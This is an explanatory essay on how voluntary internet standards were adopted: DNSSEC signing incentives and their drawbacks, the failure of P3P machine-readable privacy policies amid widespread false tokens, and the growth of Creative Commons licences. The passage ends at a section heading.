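Some country registries have encouraged signing by charging registrars less for signed domains. The Swedish registry first offered 2.5% off, which had almost no effect. It then offered 5% off for any domain signed by the end of the year, and the number of signed domains went from 4,000 to 172,000 overnight, according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012). The Dutch registry, SIDN, gave registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl domain, about 8% of the 2019 wholesale price of €3.40.

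By July 2017, 52% of .nl domains and 51% of .se domains had DNSSEC keys, compared with 0.8% in .com. The Nordic countries also differed widely. In the talk *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, van Rijswijk-Deij (2018) put the share at 58% in Norway, which had also offered discounts, and 54% in Sweden, but 3% in Iceland, 2% in Denmark and 1% in Finland.

These comparisons overstate the effect of the discounts, because the registries did more than cut prices. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* attributes adoption mainly to the discounts, but adds that the Dutch, Swedish and Czech registries had helped develop the DNSSEC standard, and that the Dutch and Czech registries had also supported work on DNS software. Norway's registry ran training courses and told registrars that they could sign domains without asking each customer. Its discounts ended in 2017,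 and the share of signed domains stayed the same.

Registrars that sell domains in several zones provide a cleaner test, because the discount varies while the company and its technical skill stay the same. Loopia completed DNSSEC only for .se domains, and the Dutch company KPN only for .nl. In their other zones, both created keys and signatures but did not send the DS record, though both could supply it when Chung and colleagues bought .com domains from them and asked for it. Binero, another Swedish registrar, had fully signed 92.9% of its .se domains, compared with 37.8% of its domains in .com, .net and .org.

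Other registrars signed nearly all their domains once they had built the system. The Dutch company PCExtreme went from 0.44% to 98.3% of its .com, .net and .org domains in ten days, although it earned no discount for them. For such companies, most of the work seems to be in setting up DNSSEC, and each further domain takes almost no effort.

This also explains why the discount worked on only some companies. At €0.28 per domain, a registrar with 100,000 domains earns €28,000 a year, while one with 50 earns €14. *Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment* (Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018) compared the large operators, which together ran the servers for about 80% of each zone's domains, with the smaller ones. In .com, which had no discount, large operators had signed 0.76% of their domains and small ones 0.96%. In the two zones with discounts, large operators were seven to thirteen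 times as likely as small ones to sign.

| | .nl, large operators | .nl, small operators | .se, large operators | .se, small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of domains signed | 62.9% | 8.5% | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of signed domains that replaced zone-signing keys as recommended | 8.2% | 39.4% | 6.2% | 43.0% |

Signing was very concentrated. Fourteen operators accounted for over 80% of the signed .nl domains, and three for over 80% in .se.

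### What happened to quality

Le and colleagues measured quality against guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Large operators mostly did well on settings they had to choose only once, such as key length. But nearly all of them used 1,024-bit zone-signing keys, which are borderline secure and which NIST says operators should replace every 90 days. More than nine in ten of the large operators' signed domains did not meet this guideline, and most of those kept the same key throughout the 14 to 18 months of data.

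The registries paid for correct signatures and checked them every day. SIDN could withhold future discounts from a registrar with many failures. Neither registry made the discount conditional on replacing keys, which is the riskiest part of running DNSSEC because a mistake can take the domain offline. As van Rijswijk-Deij put it, "No one wants to be called out of bed at 3AM".

Quality improved where the registry checked it. SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors* reports that the share of signed .nl domains with errors fell from 0.48% in late 2012 to 0.21% in early 2014. In a presentation, the registry's own researchers called the discount very successful but listed as a threat that "money might outweigh quality" (SIDN Labs, 2016).

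The comparison with small operators is less damning than it looks. A small operator that signs for €14 a year probably already cares about DNSSEC, so unsurprisingly more of them follow the guidelines. Even among small operators, most signed domains failed the test. A domain with an old 1,024-bit key is still much harder to forge than an unsigned one.

Van Rijswijk-Deij suggested tightening the conditions for the discount and moving to elliptic-curve keys, which are shorter and much stronger. He expected these keys to last 30 years or more, so operators would not need to replace them regularly. By December 2025, about 40% of signed domains under generic endings used them, according to Whisper.

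The discounts did not directly encourage validation, because the registry has no contract with internet providers. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) found that only one Dutch access provider in five supported DNSSEC, while more than half of .nl domains were signed. KPN later switched on validation for all its broadband and mobile customers, who made up 30 to 40% of Dutch internet users, according to SIDN.

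### Whether DNSSEC deserves more users

Some experts think DNSSEC's limited adoption is justified. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher and one of its best-known critics, has long argued that HTTPS makes it unnecessary for the web. If a forged DNS answer sends a browser to the wrong computer, that computer will not have a valid certificate for the site's name, and the browser will warn the user.

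Huston reached a similar conclusion by looking at the drawbacks. Signatures make DNS answers larger, and an answer that no longer fits in one packet may arrive in fragments or need a second, slower request. Operators must manage keys and coordinate changes with the parent zone. Most laptops and phones also leave validation to the resolver, so an attacker between the user and the resolver can still forge answers. Huston called DNSSEC "half-cooked" and thought its drawbacks and fragility far outweighed its protection against an obscure threat. He doubted that the largest services would sign their domains soon.

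Mistakes have also caused outages. In January 2012 NASA mishandled a key change, and its site stopped working for Comcast's customers. Some of them blamed Comcast, whose resolvers had correctly refused the broken signatures. In May 2026 DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de, began signing with several keys but published only some of them, as *Declarative DNS* (2026) describes. An error at that level can affect even unsigned domains in the zone, because the resolver cannot check the proof that they are unsigned.

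Outages also push operators to stop validating. On a mailing list for DNS operators, Warren (2019, *DNSSEC deployment incentives*) said he had switched off validation for a handful of broken domains he needed to reach, and that he had no incentive to review the list later.

The root's key has caused less trouble than many feared. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues) reports that ICANN, which coordinates the directory, first replaced the key in October 2018, a year later than planned. The second replacement, on 11 October 2026, caused no major known disruption in its first days, though Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* noted failures on some older mail servers and a home router.

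Supporters reply that HTTPS relies on DNS. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer usually checks that the applicant controls the domain, which requires a DNS lookup. An attacker who can forge the answer to that lookup may get a genuine certificate, and then no browser will show a warning. Issuers now check from several places on the internet, which makes forgery harder but does not rule it out.

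Supporters' second argument is email security. With DNSSEC, a domain can publish which certificate its mail server will use, in a form that other mail servers can trust. Mail operators have used this method, known as DANE, though browser makers declined to adopt it. A third argument came from DNSpionage, a campaign that hijacked the DNS records of dozens of organisations in the Middle East, after which ICANN renewed its call for everyone to sign their domains. DNSSEC makes some hijackings harder to carry out and easier to detect. It helps less if the attacker has broken into the domain owner's registrar account and can therefore change the DS record too.

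Nobody has counted the attacks that DNSSEC has prevented or would have prevented, so the dispute depends on judgements about risk. The critics' case is strongest for the largest web companies, which have excellent engineers, already use HTTPS and have still chosen not to sign. Most owners of small domains never made that choice. In 2017, 17 of the 20 most popular registrars could not sign the domains they hosted for customers, so the low overall signing rate is little evidence of what those customers would have wanted.

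Even organisations with similar needs differ widely. In 2018 Dutch public bodies had signed most of their domains, while Dutch banks had almost entirely ignored DNSSEC. An August 2026 article on CircleID reported checks on 905 domains in twelve sectors, which found DNSSEC on about 34% of government domains, 25% in financial services, 20% among the largest cloud companies and 3% among sports brands. The samples are small, but they suggest that technical skill matters less than whether someone is responsible for signing.

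### Automation and the certificate rule of 2026

Automation removes the step where so many Cloudflare customers gave up. The company that runs a domain's servers publishes the desired DS record in the domain and signs it with the existing key. The registry finds the record, checks the signature and updates its own zone. For a domain's first DS record, the registry has no existing key to rely on, so the company vouches for the record through one of its own domains that is already signed.

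In 2017 Chung and colleagues knew of only one registry that used this method, the Czech one. By February 2026 the registries for Switzerland, Sweden, South Africa and several other countries also used it. Generic zones such as .com need ICANN's approval first. According to APNIC, differences in how the country registries handled the details were delaying that approval, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has since published common guidelines. These advise registries to refuse any update that would break validation, and to give a new DS record a lifetime of only 5 to 15 minutes at first so that the owner can undo a mistake quickly.

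Such automation reduces the work of running DNSSEC and the risk of an outage, but someone still has to turn signing on. It would probably increase adoption most if registrars and hosts also signed domains by default, as nine of the ten registrars with the most signed domains were doing by 2017.

Since March 2026, the industry rules for HTTPS certificates have required issuers to validate DNSSEC on domains that use it. They must do so when they check that an applicant controls a domain, and when they read the record where its owner can list permitted issuers. This makes signing more useful to an owner acting alone, because it protects the domain against forged DNS answers at every issuer that follows the rules, whichever resolvers its visitors use.

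The rule binds certificate issuers but does not require domain owners to sign. If a domain has no DS record, the issuer carries on as before. Requiring domains to sign would have denied certificates, and therefore HTTPS, to roughly 93% of them. The rule can hurt only owners who have signed and made a mistake, because issuers must now refuse them certificates until they fix it. In terms of the adoption rule, this penalizes careless adopters but not owners who stay out. The Dutch registrar Realtime Register told its customers that DNSSEC was optional and strongly recommended checking that nobody had switched it on for domains that needed certificates.

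## P3P: machine-readable privacy policies from 1997

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that a browser could read and compare with the user's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, launched the project in 1997 and published version 1.0 in April 2002. Like DNSSEC, P3P required almost nothing of ordinary users. But unlike a resolver, which can check whether a DNSSEC signature is genuine, a browser cannot tell whether a company follows its P3P policy.

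P3P addressed a real problem. Someone who read the privacy policy of every site they visited, once a year, would need about 244 hours, according to an estimate in Cranor's *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, a 2012 review of P3P and similar schemes. Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had sat on the group that steered the specification, according to *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her review is therefore a critical account by an insider.

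### From the policy file to the cookie

A site's full P3P policy is a file in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information. It lists the company's contact details and whether users can see the data held about them, and may describe how to settle a dispute. It also contains one or more statements, each covering a set of data. For each statement, the site chooses from fixed lists of 17 data categories, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five retention periods. An online shop might declare that it collects postal addresses, uses them to complete orders, shares them only with companies that help it do so, and keeps them no longer than it needs to. The site normally puts a reference file in a standard place on its server so that browsers can find the policy.

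The specification also offered a faster summary for cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in a browser to recognise it later. This compact policy is a string of three- or four-character tokens that the server sends with the cookie. A simple one might be NOI CUR OUR STP NAV.

| Token | What the site declares |
|---|---|
| NOI | It keeps no information identified with the user |
| CUR | It uses the data to provide the service the user asked for |
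| OUR | It shares the data only with companies that help it do this |
| STP | It keeps the data only as long as that purpose requires |
| NAV | It records which pages the user visits and for how long |

The P3P specification requires a site that sends a compact policy to publish a full one as well, and to make its statements in good faith.

The fixed lists caused years of argument. Some members of the working group thought consumers wanted to know only whether a site shared their data. Companies wanted to distinguish between parent companies, subsidiaries, business partners and others, and Cranor at one point counted about three dozen proposed kinds of recipient. The compromise of six kinds still left gaps. Praxagora's *Promises, Promises, Promises* objected that the most restrictive option, "Ourselves and/or our agents", would let a merged financial group pass customer data from its mutual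 funds to its bank and then to its life insurer.

Compact policies were cruder still, because they could not group data into separate statements. If an honest site shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself, its compact policy would list both as collected and shared, which could make the site look worse than it was.

### Why the working group dropped negotiation

In the original plan, users would set their preferences once, and the browser would negotiate acceptable terms with the site, perhaps accepting a discount in exchange for data. Supporters hoped this would create a market in which people chose websites partly for their privacy practices.

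The final specification left out negotiation. According to Cranor, this was mainly because negotiation was complicated to build and companies showed little interest in it, but the developers also doubted that it would help consumers. Cranor and Paul Resnick had found in a theoretical analysis that negotiation would probably encourage websites to adopt strategies that did nothing for users' privacy.

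Outside critics had similar worries. In June 2000 two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, published *Pretty Poor Privacy*, an assessment of P3P. According to a summary on the news site LinuxSecurity, P3P's developers had withdrawn earlier versions because they recognised that negotiation would burden users and that many people would oppose the automatic transfer of personal information.

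Without negotiation, P3P became a system of take-it-or-leave-it notices. The browser could warn the user or block a cookie, but it could not request better terms from the site.

### A tool for users or a substitute for law

P3P grew out of the threat of regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began holding privacy workshops in June 1996, and several privacy bills were before Congress by early 1997. The Department of Commerce favoured self-regulation but wanted it to have "teeth". Companies helped design P3P. *P3P Protocol and Data Transport Working Group Draft White Paper* (DesAutels, Lucas and Reagle, 1998) lists contributors from Microsoft, IBM, AT&T, Sony and the advertising company MatchLogic, among others.

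Some privacy advocates opposed P3P from the beginning, arguing that industry groups were using it as an excuse to delay enforceable privacy rights. *Pretty Poor Privacy* called instead for legal standards and for technology that collected less personal information. P3P's supporters replied that it would complement privacy law and was never meant to replace it, and that a browser that could read policies would be useful with or without a statute.

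By the time the specification came out in 2002, government pressure had eased and, according to Cranor, industry had largely lost interest. Six months later, LinuxSecurity's *Promise Of P3P Stalls As Backers Regroup* described large software companies adopting P3P while individual websites neglected it. The timing supports the critics' view of why companies had taken part, but it does not show that P3P delayed a privacy law, since the United States still had no comprehensive one in 2012, long after most companies had stopped caring about P3P.

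### How many sites adopted it

In the summer of 2003, researchers at AT&T, including Cranor, ran the first large automated survey. They checked 5,856 sites from ten lists, which included popular sites, online shops, news sites, children's sites and US government sites. They found P3P on 588, or about 10% of the 5,739 sites that responded.

Cranor, Egelman and colleagues checked the same lists again in February 2006 (*P3P Deployment on Websites*, 2007). The overall share had risen to 13.6%, though it had fallen on some lists.

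| List | Sites in list | With P3P, 2003 | With P3P, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular sites | 85 | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Online shops | 1,017 | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| News sites | 2,429 | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Children's sites | 900 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| US government sites | 344 | 2.1% | 32.4% |
| All ten lists | 5,856 | 10.2% | 13.6% |

The number of government sites with P3P rose from about 7 to 104, while the total for all ten lists rose by about 148. Most of the growth therefore came from a small group of sites, many of which were legally required to adopt P3P.

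The same researchers also measured how often search results had P3P policies. In 2005 they took 19,999 queries from a week of searches on AOL, a large internet provider, and checked the top 20 results from each of three search engines. About 10% of the results had P3P policies. For 940 shopping queries, which they ran on Google and Yahoo, the share was 21%.

These percentages overstate how many companies had chosen P3P, because the same sites appeared repeatedly. The 20 most common domains accounted for over half of the results with P3P. Yahoo's policy alone accounted for 28%, partly because Yahoo automatically attached it to websites that it hosted for customers. This default spread P3P to thousands of sites without any work by their owners, but the policy described Yahoo's practices, which could be very different from those of the customer running the site.

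Reay, Beatty and colleagues (2007) found that P3P adoption was stagnant. In *A Survey and Analysis of the P3P Protocol's Agents, Adoption, Maintenance*, they compared a pilot survey from February 2005 and a full survey from that November with the 2003 results. They also found that errors were common and that website owners did very little to maintain their policies.

The two teams disagree partly because they counted different sites. Several of the 2003 lists were no longer available, so Reay's team replaced them with traffic rankings from Alexa, a web-measurement company, and a magazine's list of the 400 largest online shops. *An Exploratory Analysis of the State of Online Privacy* (Reay, 2007) also criticised the 2003 survey for using lists that excluded "adult" and children's sites without defining those categories, lacking statistical tests, and using software that overlooked errors it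 could work around. Reay's team used the W3C's official checking tool instead.

Small samples made some of the differences extreme. In February 2005, Reay's team found P3P on 34% of 32 British sites. Cranor and colleagues found it on 3% of 3,748 sites with .uk addresses, although their sample came mostly from English-language searches and missed British sites with .com addresses.

The two studies' results on the main trend are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both found strong growth among government sites. Cranor and colleagues' repeat survey found flat or falling adoption among online shops and the most popular sites. It found some growth among the 30,000 domains that AOL users clicked on most, from 8.5% in December 2005 to 9.8% a year later. At that pace, P3P would have needed decades to reach half of them.

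### Internet Explorer 6 and the default setting

Microsoft gave websites their strongest reason to adopt P3P in 2001, when it released Internet Explorer 6. When an advertising network places an advert on a news page, it can send a cookie that lets it recognise the same browser on other sites. By default, Internet Explorer 6 blocked such third-party cookies if they arrived without a compact policy. It also blocked them if the policy contained a combination of tokens that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory, such as one declaring that a company used identifiable data without giving people a choice.

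Microsoft was in effect enforcing P3P through the most widely used browser of the time. A company that sent no tokens immediately and visibly lost its cookies. But the browser could not check whether tokens were true, so a company that sent false ones lost nothing. In terms of the adoption rule, the chance of getting caught was close to one for not sending tokens and close to zero for lying.

P3P spread widely among advertising networks and reached about a third of the most popular websites, but it never became common elsewhere. Some companies adopted it to present themselves as leaders on privacy. According to Cranor, most of the others adopted it to stop Internet Explorer 6 from blocking their cookies.

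Users had little to do with P3P. Internet Explorer's menus never mentioned it by name, and when Cranor asked hundreds of people at talks, almost nobody outside groups of privacy experts had heard of it. Netscape 7 supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did.

P3P might have mattered more to users if they had seen its information when they were choosing a site. Cranor's group built a search engine, Privacy Finder, that showed a small privacy meter beside each result. In one experiment, 89 participants used a version of it to buy two items with their own credit cards. The researchers set the prices so that the shops with the best privacy policies were the most expensive. Without the meters, most people bought from the cheapest shops, but with them a significant number paid extra for privacy, especially for an item the researchers expected to be sensitive. The effect was strongest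 when the meters appeared in the search results, before people had visited any shops.

That benefit depends on accurate policies, and many were inaccurate. Of 14,720 full policies that Cranor and colleagues checked, 73% broke the specification's format, although only 9% had errors that prevented software from reading them. The researchers also compared the P3P policies of 21 popular sites with the written ones and found conflicts at every site. Ticketmaster declared that it collected no identifiable data, although customers had to enter their names and payment details to buy tickets. The bank Wachovia declared that it did no marketing, contradicting its written policy, and its customer service staff denied that it had a P3P policy.

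Some of the errors were harmless or even cautious. Yahoo, for example, declared more uses of data in its P3P policy than in its written one. Because the P3P format required sites to say how long they kept data, 12 of the 21 sites disclosed this in their P3P policies but not in their written ones.

### The false compact policies of 2010

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) studied the tokens that Internet Explorer used. In August 2010 they visited 55,636 web addresses, taken mainly from Privacy Finder's records, plus the 100 most visited sites, 75 advertising networks and 3,417 sites certified by the privacy-seal company TRUSTe. They received compact policies from 33,139.

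Software then checked the policies for three kinds of error: invalid tokens, missing required types of token, and contradictions, such as declaring that the site telephones people to sell things but does not collect phone numbers. The software found at least one error in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Missing tokens were the most common error, found in 19% of all the policies. Only 21% of sites with compact policies had the full policy that the specification required.

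Internet Explorer's default setting would have accepted about 98% of the policies with errors. The browser looked only for forbidden combinations of tokens. It ignored tokens it did not recognise and did not check whether any were missing, so a policy made entirely of nonsense passed. Amazon's entire compact policy was AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 was the word HONK. By 2010 Facebook's policy consisted of two tokens about settling disputes and did not mention what data the company collected.

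Many sites had copied their tokens. A page on Microsoft's support site recommended CAO PSA OUR as a fix for a technical problem with cookies, although this string lacked two required types of token. The researchers found it on 2,756 sites. A blog post on the website of O'Reilly, a technical publisher, offered another string that would pass any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites used it. That string was correctly formed, so the software counted it as error-free. The researchers then looked for written policies on 30 of the sites using it. They found none on half of those sites, and the policies on the rest did not match the tokens.

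The count of 11,176 probably understates how many policies were false, because the software could not detect false claims in a correctly formatted policy. It also includes honest mistakes, such as swapped letters and tokens from early drafts. Sites with certain kinds of contradiction were more likely than average to have full policies, which suggests that they were trying to comply. Six domains accounted for 40% of the errors, and counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24%. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole web.

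But typing mistakes cannot explain AMZN or the thousands of identical strings copied from web pages about getting past the filter. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wanted to avoid having cookies blocked and did not consider whether their tokens were accurate. They expected fewer errors if Internet Explorer rejected malformed policies, but warned that harder-to-detect errors might replace them.

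### Microsoft and Google in 2012

In February 2012, the discovery that Google was getting around cookie blocking in Apple's Safari browser drew attention to Internet Explorer as well. Cranor wrote that Google, Facebook and many others were circumventing Internet Explorer's protections. Two days later, Dean Hachamovitch, who led Microsoft's work on the browser, accused Google of bypassing users' privacy settings. Google had been sending a plain English sentence in place of the P3P tokens. Because the sentence contained no forbidden tokens, Internet Explorer accepted the cookies.

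Google replied that Microsoft's demand was impractical for modern web services and pointed out that the 2010 study had found over 11,000 sites without valid policies. Microsoft was right about the effect on users, many of whom relied on the filter without knowing it. But Microsoft had also written the filter that accepted invalid policies and published the advice that thousands of sites copied. It removed the page with that advice only after the 2010 study appeared. The study had found errors in the compact policies of several Microsoft sites, including MSN.

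Facebook had also replaced its tokens with a sentence stating that it had no P3P policy and a link to an explanation. The company argued that the standard was out of date and that most modern browsers did not fully support it. Cranor suggested another likely reason. Facebook gave people no way to opt out of tracking, and compact policies tended to overstate how sites used data. Internet Explorer, which accepted cookies sent with invalid tokens, would probably have blocked Facebook's cookies if the company had described its practices truthfully.

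### Federal websites and the lack of enforcement

US federal agencies were the one group legally required to post machine-readable privacy policies, under the E-Government Act of 2002, and P3P was the established way to do so. Cranor and colleagues thought the act probably explained the jump in adoption among government sites. About two-thirds of the sites on their government list still had no P3P in 2006, but Reay notes that the list came from a directory that also included state sites, which the act did not bind. Agencies took the requirement seriously for years. *Many Failures*, the World Privacy Forum's history of privacy self-regulation, records that the Department of Health and Human Services issued its own rules for machine-readable policies in 2010.

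Government sites also made fewer mistakes. In Reay's November 2005 survey, 13% of US government sites with P3P had errors in the format of their policies. The figure was 69% for P3P sites displaying a privacy seal from BBBOnline, a business-run certification scheme, even though the seal was supposed to show that a site took privacy seriously. Government sites had less reason to cheat, since few depended on advertising cookies.

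Companies that published false P3P policies faced almost no risk. At a W3C workshop in November 2002, officials from the European Commission, Ontario's privacy commissioner and the New York attorney general's office said that a P3P policy bound a company just as its written policy did. The FTC could already act against deceptive privacy policies. But by June 2012 no regulator had publicly taken action over a P3P policy.

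Private checks did little better. Leon and colleagues found errors at 134 of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies, about the same rate as elsewhere. TRUSTe said its reviews did not cover P3P and that it did not expect to add it. In March 2011 users brought a class action against Amazon, claiming among other things that its P3P tokens circumvented their browser settings. A judge dismissed the case that December, largely because the plaintiffs had not alleged any harm, but allowed one claim in a revised complaint to proceed in June 2012. Users sued Facebook and Google over similar tokens that year.

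### The end of the standard

The W3C closed the P3P working group in 2006 because too few companies were taking part. Version 1.1, which would have let compact policies group data properly, stayed a draft. Websites kept sending tokens for years afterwards because Internet Explorer still checked for them. Microsoft removed P3P from its browsers in Windows 10, and the W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

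Explanations for P3P's failure vary. Companies complained that the vocabulary was too complicated or could not describe their practices, and TRUSTe's president blamed barriers to implementation and consumers' lack of interest. Cranor thought that the lack of incentives mattered more. The response to Internet Explorer 6 supports this view, because thousands of sites found a way to send tokens once their cookies depended on it. They had much less reason to make the tokens accurate, and Cranor concluded that without outside enforcement P3P had become a "useless standard".

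Cranor expected companies to cheat in the same way on any successor that offered adopters real benefits. For this reason, she doubted in 2012 that newer voluntary schemes such as Do Not Track would succeed. A law could require companies to adopt a standard or give legal protection to those that did, but regulators would still have to check the declarations. Cranor also suggested simplifying declarations by having companies choose from a few standard privacy policies, each with its own icon, similar to Creative Commons copyright licences.

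## Creative Commons: standard copyright licences from 2002

The Creative Commons licences that Cranor wanted privacy policies to imitate are ready-made permissions that people can attach to their writing, photographs or music. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and others founded the non-profit Creative Commons in 2001, and it released its first licences in December 2002. By its own count, more than a billion works were under its licences or public domain tools by 2015.

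### Four conditions and six licences

In most countries, copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a text or takes a photograph. Other people may not copy, publish or adapt the work without permission, apart from exceptions such as quotation or, in the United States, fair use. Before 2002, authors who wanted strangers to reuse their work usually had to answer requests one by one or hire a lawyer to draft a licence.

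Creative Commons reduced the decision to four conditions:

- Attribution (BY): reusers must credit the author.
- NonCommercial (NC): reusers may not use the work mainly for commercial gain.
- ShareAlike (SA): anyone who publishes an adaptation must put it under the same or a compatible licence.
- NoDerivatives (ND): reusers may not publish adaptations.

Since 2004 every licence has required attribution. The author chooses whether to allow commercial use, and whether to allow adaptations freely, only under ShareAlike, or not at all. Combining these choices gives six licences.

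| Licence | Commercial use | Published adaptations | Share of works, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BY | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| BY-SA | Yes | Under the same licence | 37% |
| BY-ND | Yes | No | 2% |
| BY-NC | No | Yes | 6% |
| BY-NC-SA | No | Under the same licence | 13% |
| BY-NC-ND | No | No | 14% |

The other 8% were in the public domain, mostly through CC0, a tool with which owners give up their copyright.

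Each licence comes in three forms: a plain one-page summary of what readers may do, a legal text with the binding terms, and code that lets search engines find works by licence. Authors can stop offering a work under a licence, but they cannot withdraw the permission from people who already have it.

### How many works carry a licence

Nobody has to register to use a Creative Commons licence, so the organisation has always had to estimate how widely its licences are used. Licensors normally link to their chosen licence's web page, and the early counts came from Yahoo searches for pages with such links. According to its *Notes on CC adoption metrics from The Power of Open*, Creative Commons produced a yearly series by averaging the daily counts for each December. For six of the licences, it used the photo-sharing site Flickr's own count whenever that was higher.

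| Date | Count | What Creative Commons counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | 943,000 | Pages linking to a licence, from Yahoo |
| End of 2006 | 50.8 million | The same, or Flickr's count where higher |
| End of 2007 | 137.6 million | The same |
| End of 2010 | 407.7 million | The same |
| 2014 | 882 million | Works, from Google's data plus large sites missing from it |
| 2015 | 1.12 billion | Works, from Google and large platforms |
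| 2017 | 1.4 billion | Works |
| December 2022 | Over 2.7 billion | Web pages in Google's index |
| April 2026 | "Tens of billions" | Works, with no method given |

The early figures are unreliable. According to Creative Commons' *Metrics/License statistics*, Yahoo found "well over 5m" pages on 18 February 2005 and 10 million a week later. Creative Commons (2007) admitted that search-engine counts were volatile and hard to verify, and called it a "big mistake" not to have encouraged outside statisticians to analyse them. Page counts also differ from the number of works, because a blog with a licence link at the foot of every page adds hundreds to the total, while an album page with forty photos may add one.

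Later reports also changed the figures for earlier years. Bollier, in *Soaring Use of Creative Commons Licenses*, quotes the 2014 report's figure of 50 million for 2006, which fits the Yahoo series. Creative Commons' *State of the Commons* (2015) gives 140 million for 2006. That is close to the Yahoo count for the end of 2007, so the figure may be labelled with the wrong year.

The general trend is still clear. The count grew about 146-fold from 2003 to 2007, tripled in the next three years, and then took about five years to nearly triple again. The most recent figures cannot be compared with these, because the 2022 figure counts pages, and Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) mentions "tens of billions" of works only in passing.

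All of these are totals, not shares. Almost everyone who writes or takes photographs owns copyrights, so the possible users are most of humanity and nobody knows how many works they have made. A share can be worked out only for particular collections:

- All of Wikipedia's 42.5 million articles were under BY-SA in 2016, according to Creative Commons' *State of the Commons* for that year.
- In the Free Music Archive, 97% of tracks had a licence or were in the public domain.
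- Europeana, a digital library of European museums and archives, had 27.7 million such objects among more than 54 million records, or about half.
- Flickr had 381 million. It had announced in 2011 that it held six billion photos, so the share was probably no more than about 6%.
- For journal articles, Creative Commons counted 1.4 million in 2015. Publishers were then issuing roughly 2.5 million a year, so all the licensed articles ever published came to little more than half of one year's output.

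Creative Commons' share on Flickr is close to DNSSEC's share of domains. But a photographer who uses a Creative Commons licence loses nothing when other photographers keep all their rights, whereas early PGP users had almost nobody to exchange encrypted email with.

### Why one adopter is enough

Suppose a hobby photographer puts a BY licence on a picture of a bridge. A teacher can now print it in a worksheet, and a local newspaper can publish it with her name underneath, without writing to her. She gets a wider audience and fewer emails even if no one else uses the licence. The teacher and the newspaper gain too, and they don't have to install or sign anything. Choosing the licence takes only a few seconds, so its modest stand-alone benefit is enough to justify using it, and critical mass under the adoption rule is zero.

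The licences also became more useful as more works carried them. Because millions of works use the same six licences, a reuser who has read the BY licence for one work knows the terms for every other work under it, and search engines can filter by licence. Creative Commons protects this uniformity through its trademark, since anyone who adds restrictions to a licence may no longer present the work as Creative Commons licensed.

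The licences are also enforceable under existing copyright law. Each one permits reuse on certain conditions, so a reuser who breaks the conditions has no permission and is infringing copyright. In an early test, a Dutch gossip magazine printed four family photos that Adam Curry, a former MTV presenter, had put on Flickr under BY-NC-SA. Its publisher, Audax, argued that a note on Flickr calling the photos public had misled it. In March 2006 a court in Amsterdam held that the licence applied anyway and that a professional publisher should have checked the terms or asked Curry. It ordered the magazine not to print the photos again without permission, on pain of a fine. In 2008 a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that breaking the conditions of a free-software licence can be copyright infringement and not merely a breach of contract.

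How much the law matters in practice is debatable. Creative Commons says that the licences work because people choose to follow them, that lawsuits to enforce them are rare, and that many of those who sue are not acting in good faith. But lawsuits could equally be rare because the threat of one is enough to make people comply. Either way, the author got legal backing without having to pay for it or wait for a regulator to take an interest.

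### Flickr, Wikipedia and research funders

Flickr added the licences to its settings in June 2004. Members could choose one for a single photo or for everything they uploaded from then on, but "all rights reserved" remained the default. By 2015 Flickr had 356 million licensed photos, almost a third of all the works Creative Commons had counted. The setting made licensing easy for people who already liked the idea, but most members evidently kept the default.

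Wikipedia contributors must accept the site's licence whenever they save an edit. Until 2009 that was the GNU Free Documentation License, which the Free Software Foundation had written for software manuals. It required anyone who copied an article to include the full text of the licence, and it prevented Wikipedia from mixing its text with material under BY-SA. Wikipedia could not realistically have asked every past contributor for new permission, but they had all agreed to the existing licence "or any later version". In November 2008 the Free Software Foundation therefore issued a new version that let wikis move to BY-SA before August 2009. Of the 17,462 people who voted on the move, about 76% supported it, 10% opposed it and the rest had no opinion. Wikipedia switched in June 2009, which put millions of articles under a Creative Commons licence at once.

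The switch may have affected the totals. BY, BY-SA and the public domain tools are often called "free culture" licences because they allow both commercial use and adaptations. Their share of the count had grown slowly to 32% by the end of 2008, then jumped to 41% a year later. Creative Commons did not give a cause, but Wikipedia is the obvious candidate. In its 2015 report the organisation took the rising share, by then 64%, as a sign that more people were choosing these licences. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, doubted it, because 356 million of the 391 million images in the report came from Flickr, where nearly three-quarters did not have a free licence. This suggests that the rise reflects decisions by a few sites such as Wikipedia more than changing preferences among individuals.

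Research funders used their money to promote BY. Scientists already had a reason to care about licences, because the open-access movement generally regards BY as the only one that makes an article fully open. In April 2013 the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, and the UK's public research councils began requiring BY for articles whose publication fees they paid. Wellcome had already said that it would hold back the last payment on a grant if the resulting papers broke its open-access policy. The Gates Foundation followed in 2015, and Creative Commons reported that the foundations adopting open policies that year together gave out about $1.9 billion. Plan S, an agreement among mainly European funders, has normally required BY since 2021 for articles from the research they pay for.

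These rules have little effect on the total, since the 1.4 million open-access articles with a Creative Commons licence were about 0.1% of the works counted in 2015. They matter because scientists who want a grant must accept them, whatever they think of open licensing. About half of the articles, 675,000, used the BY licence.

### Disputes, mislabelled works and uneven use

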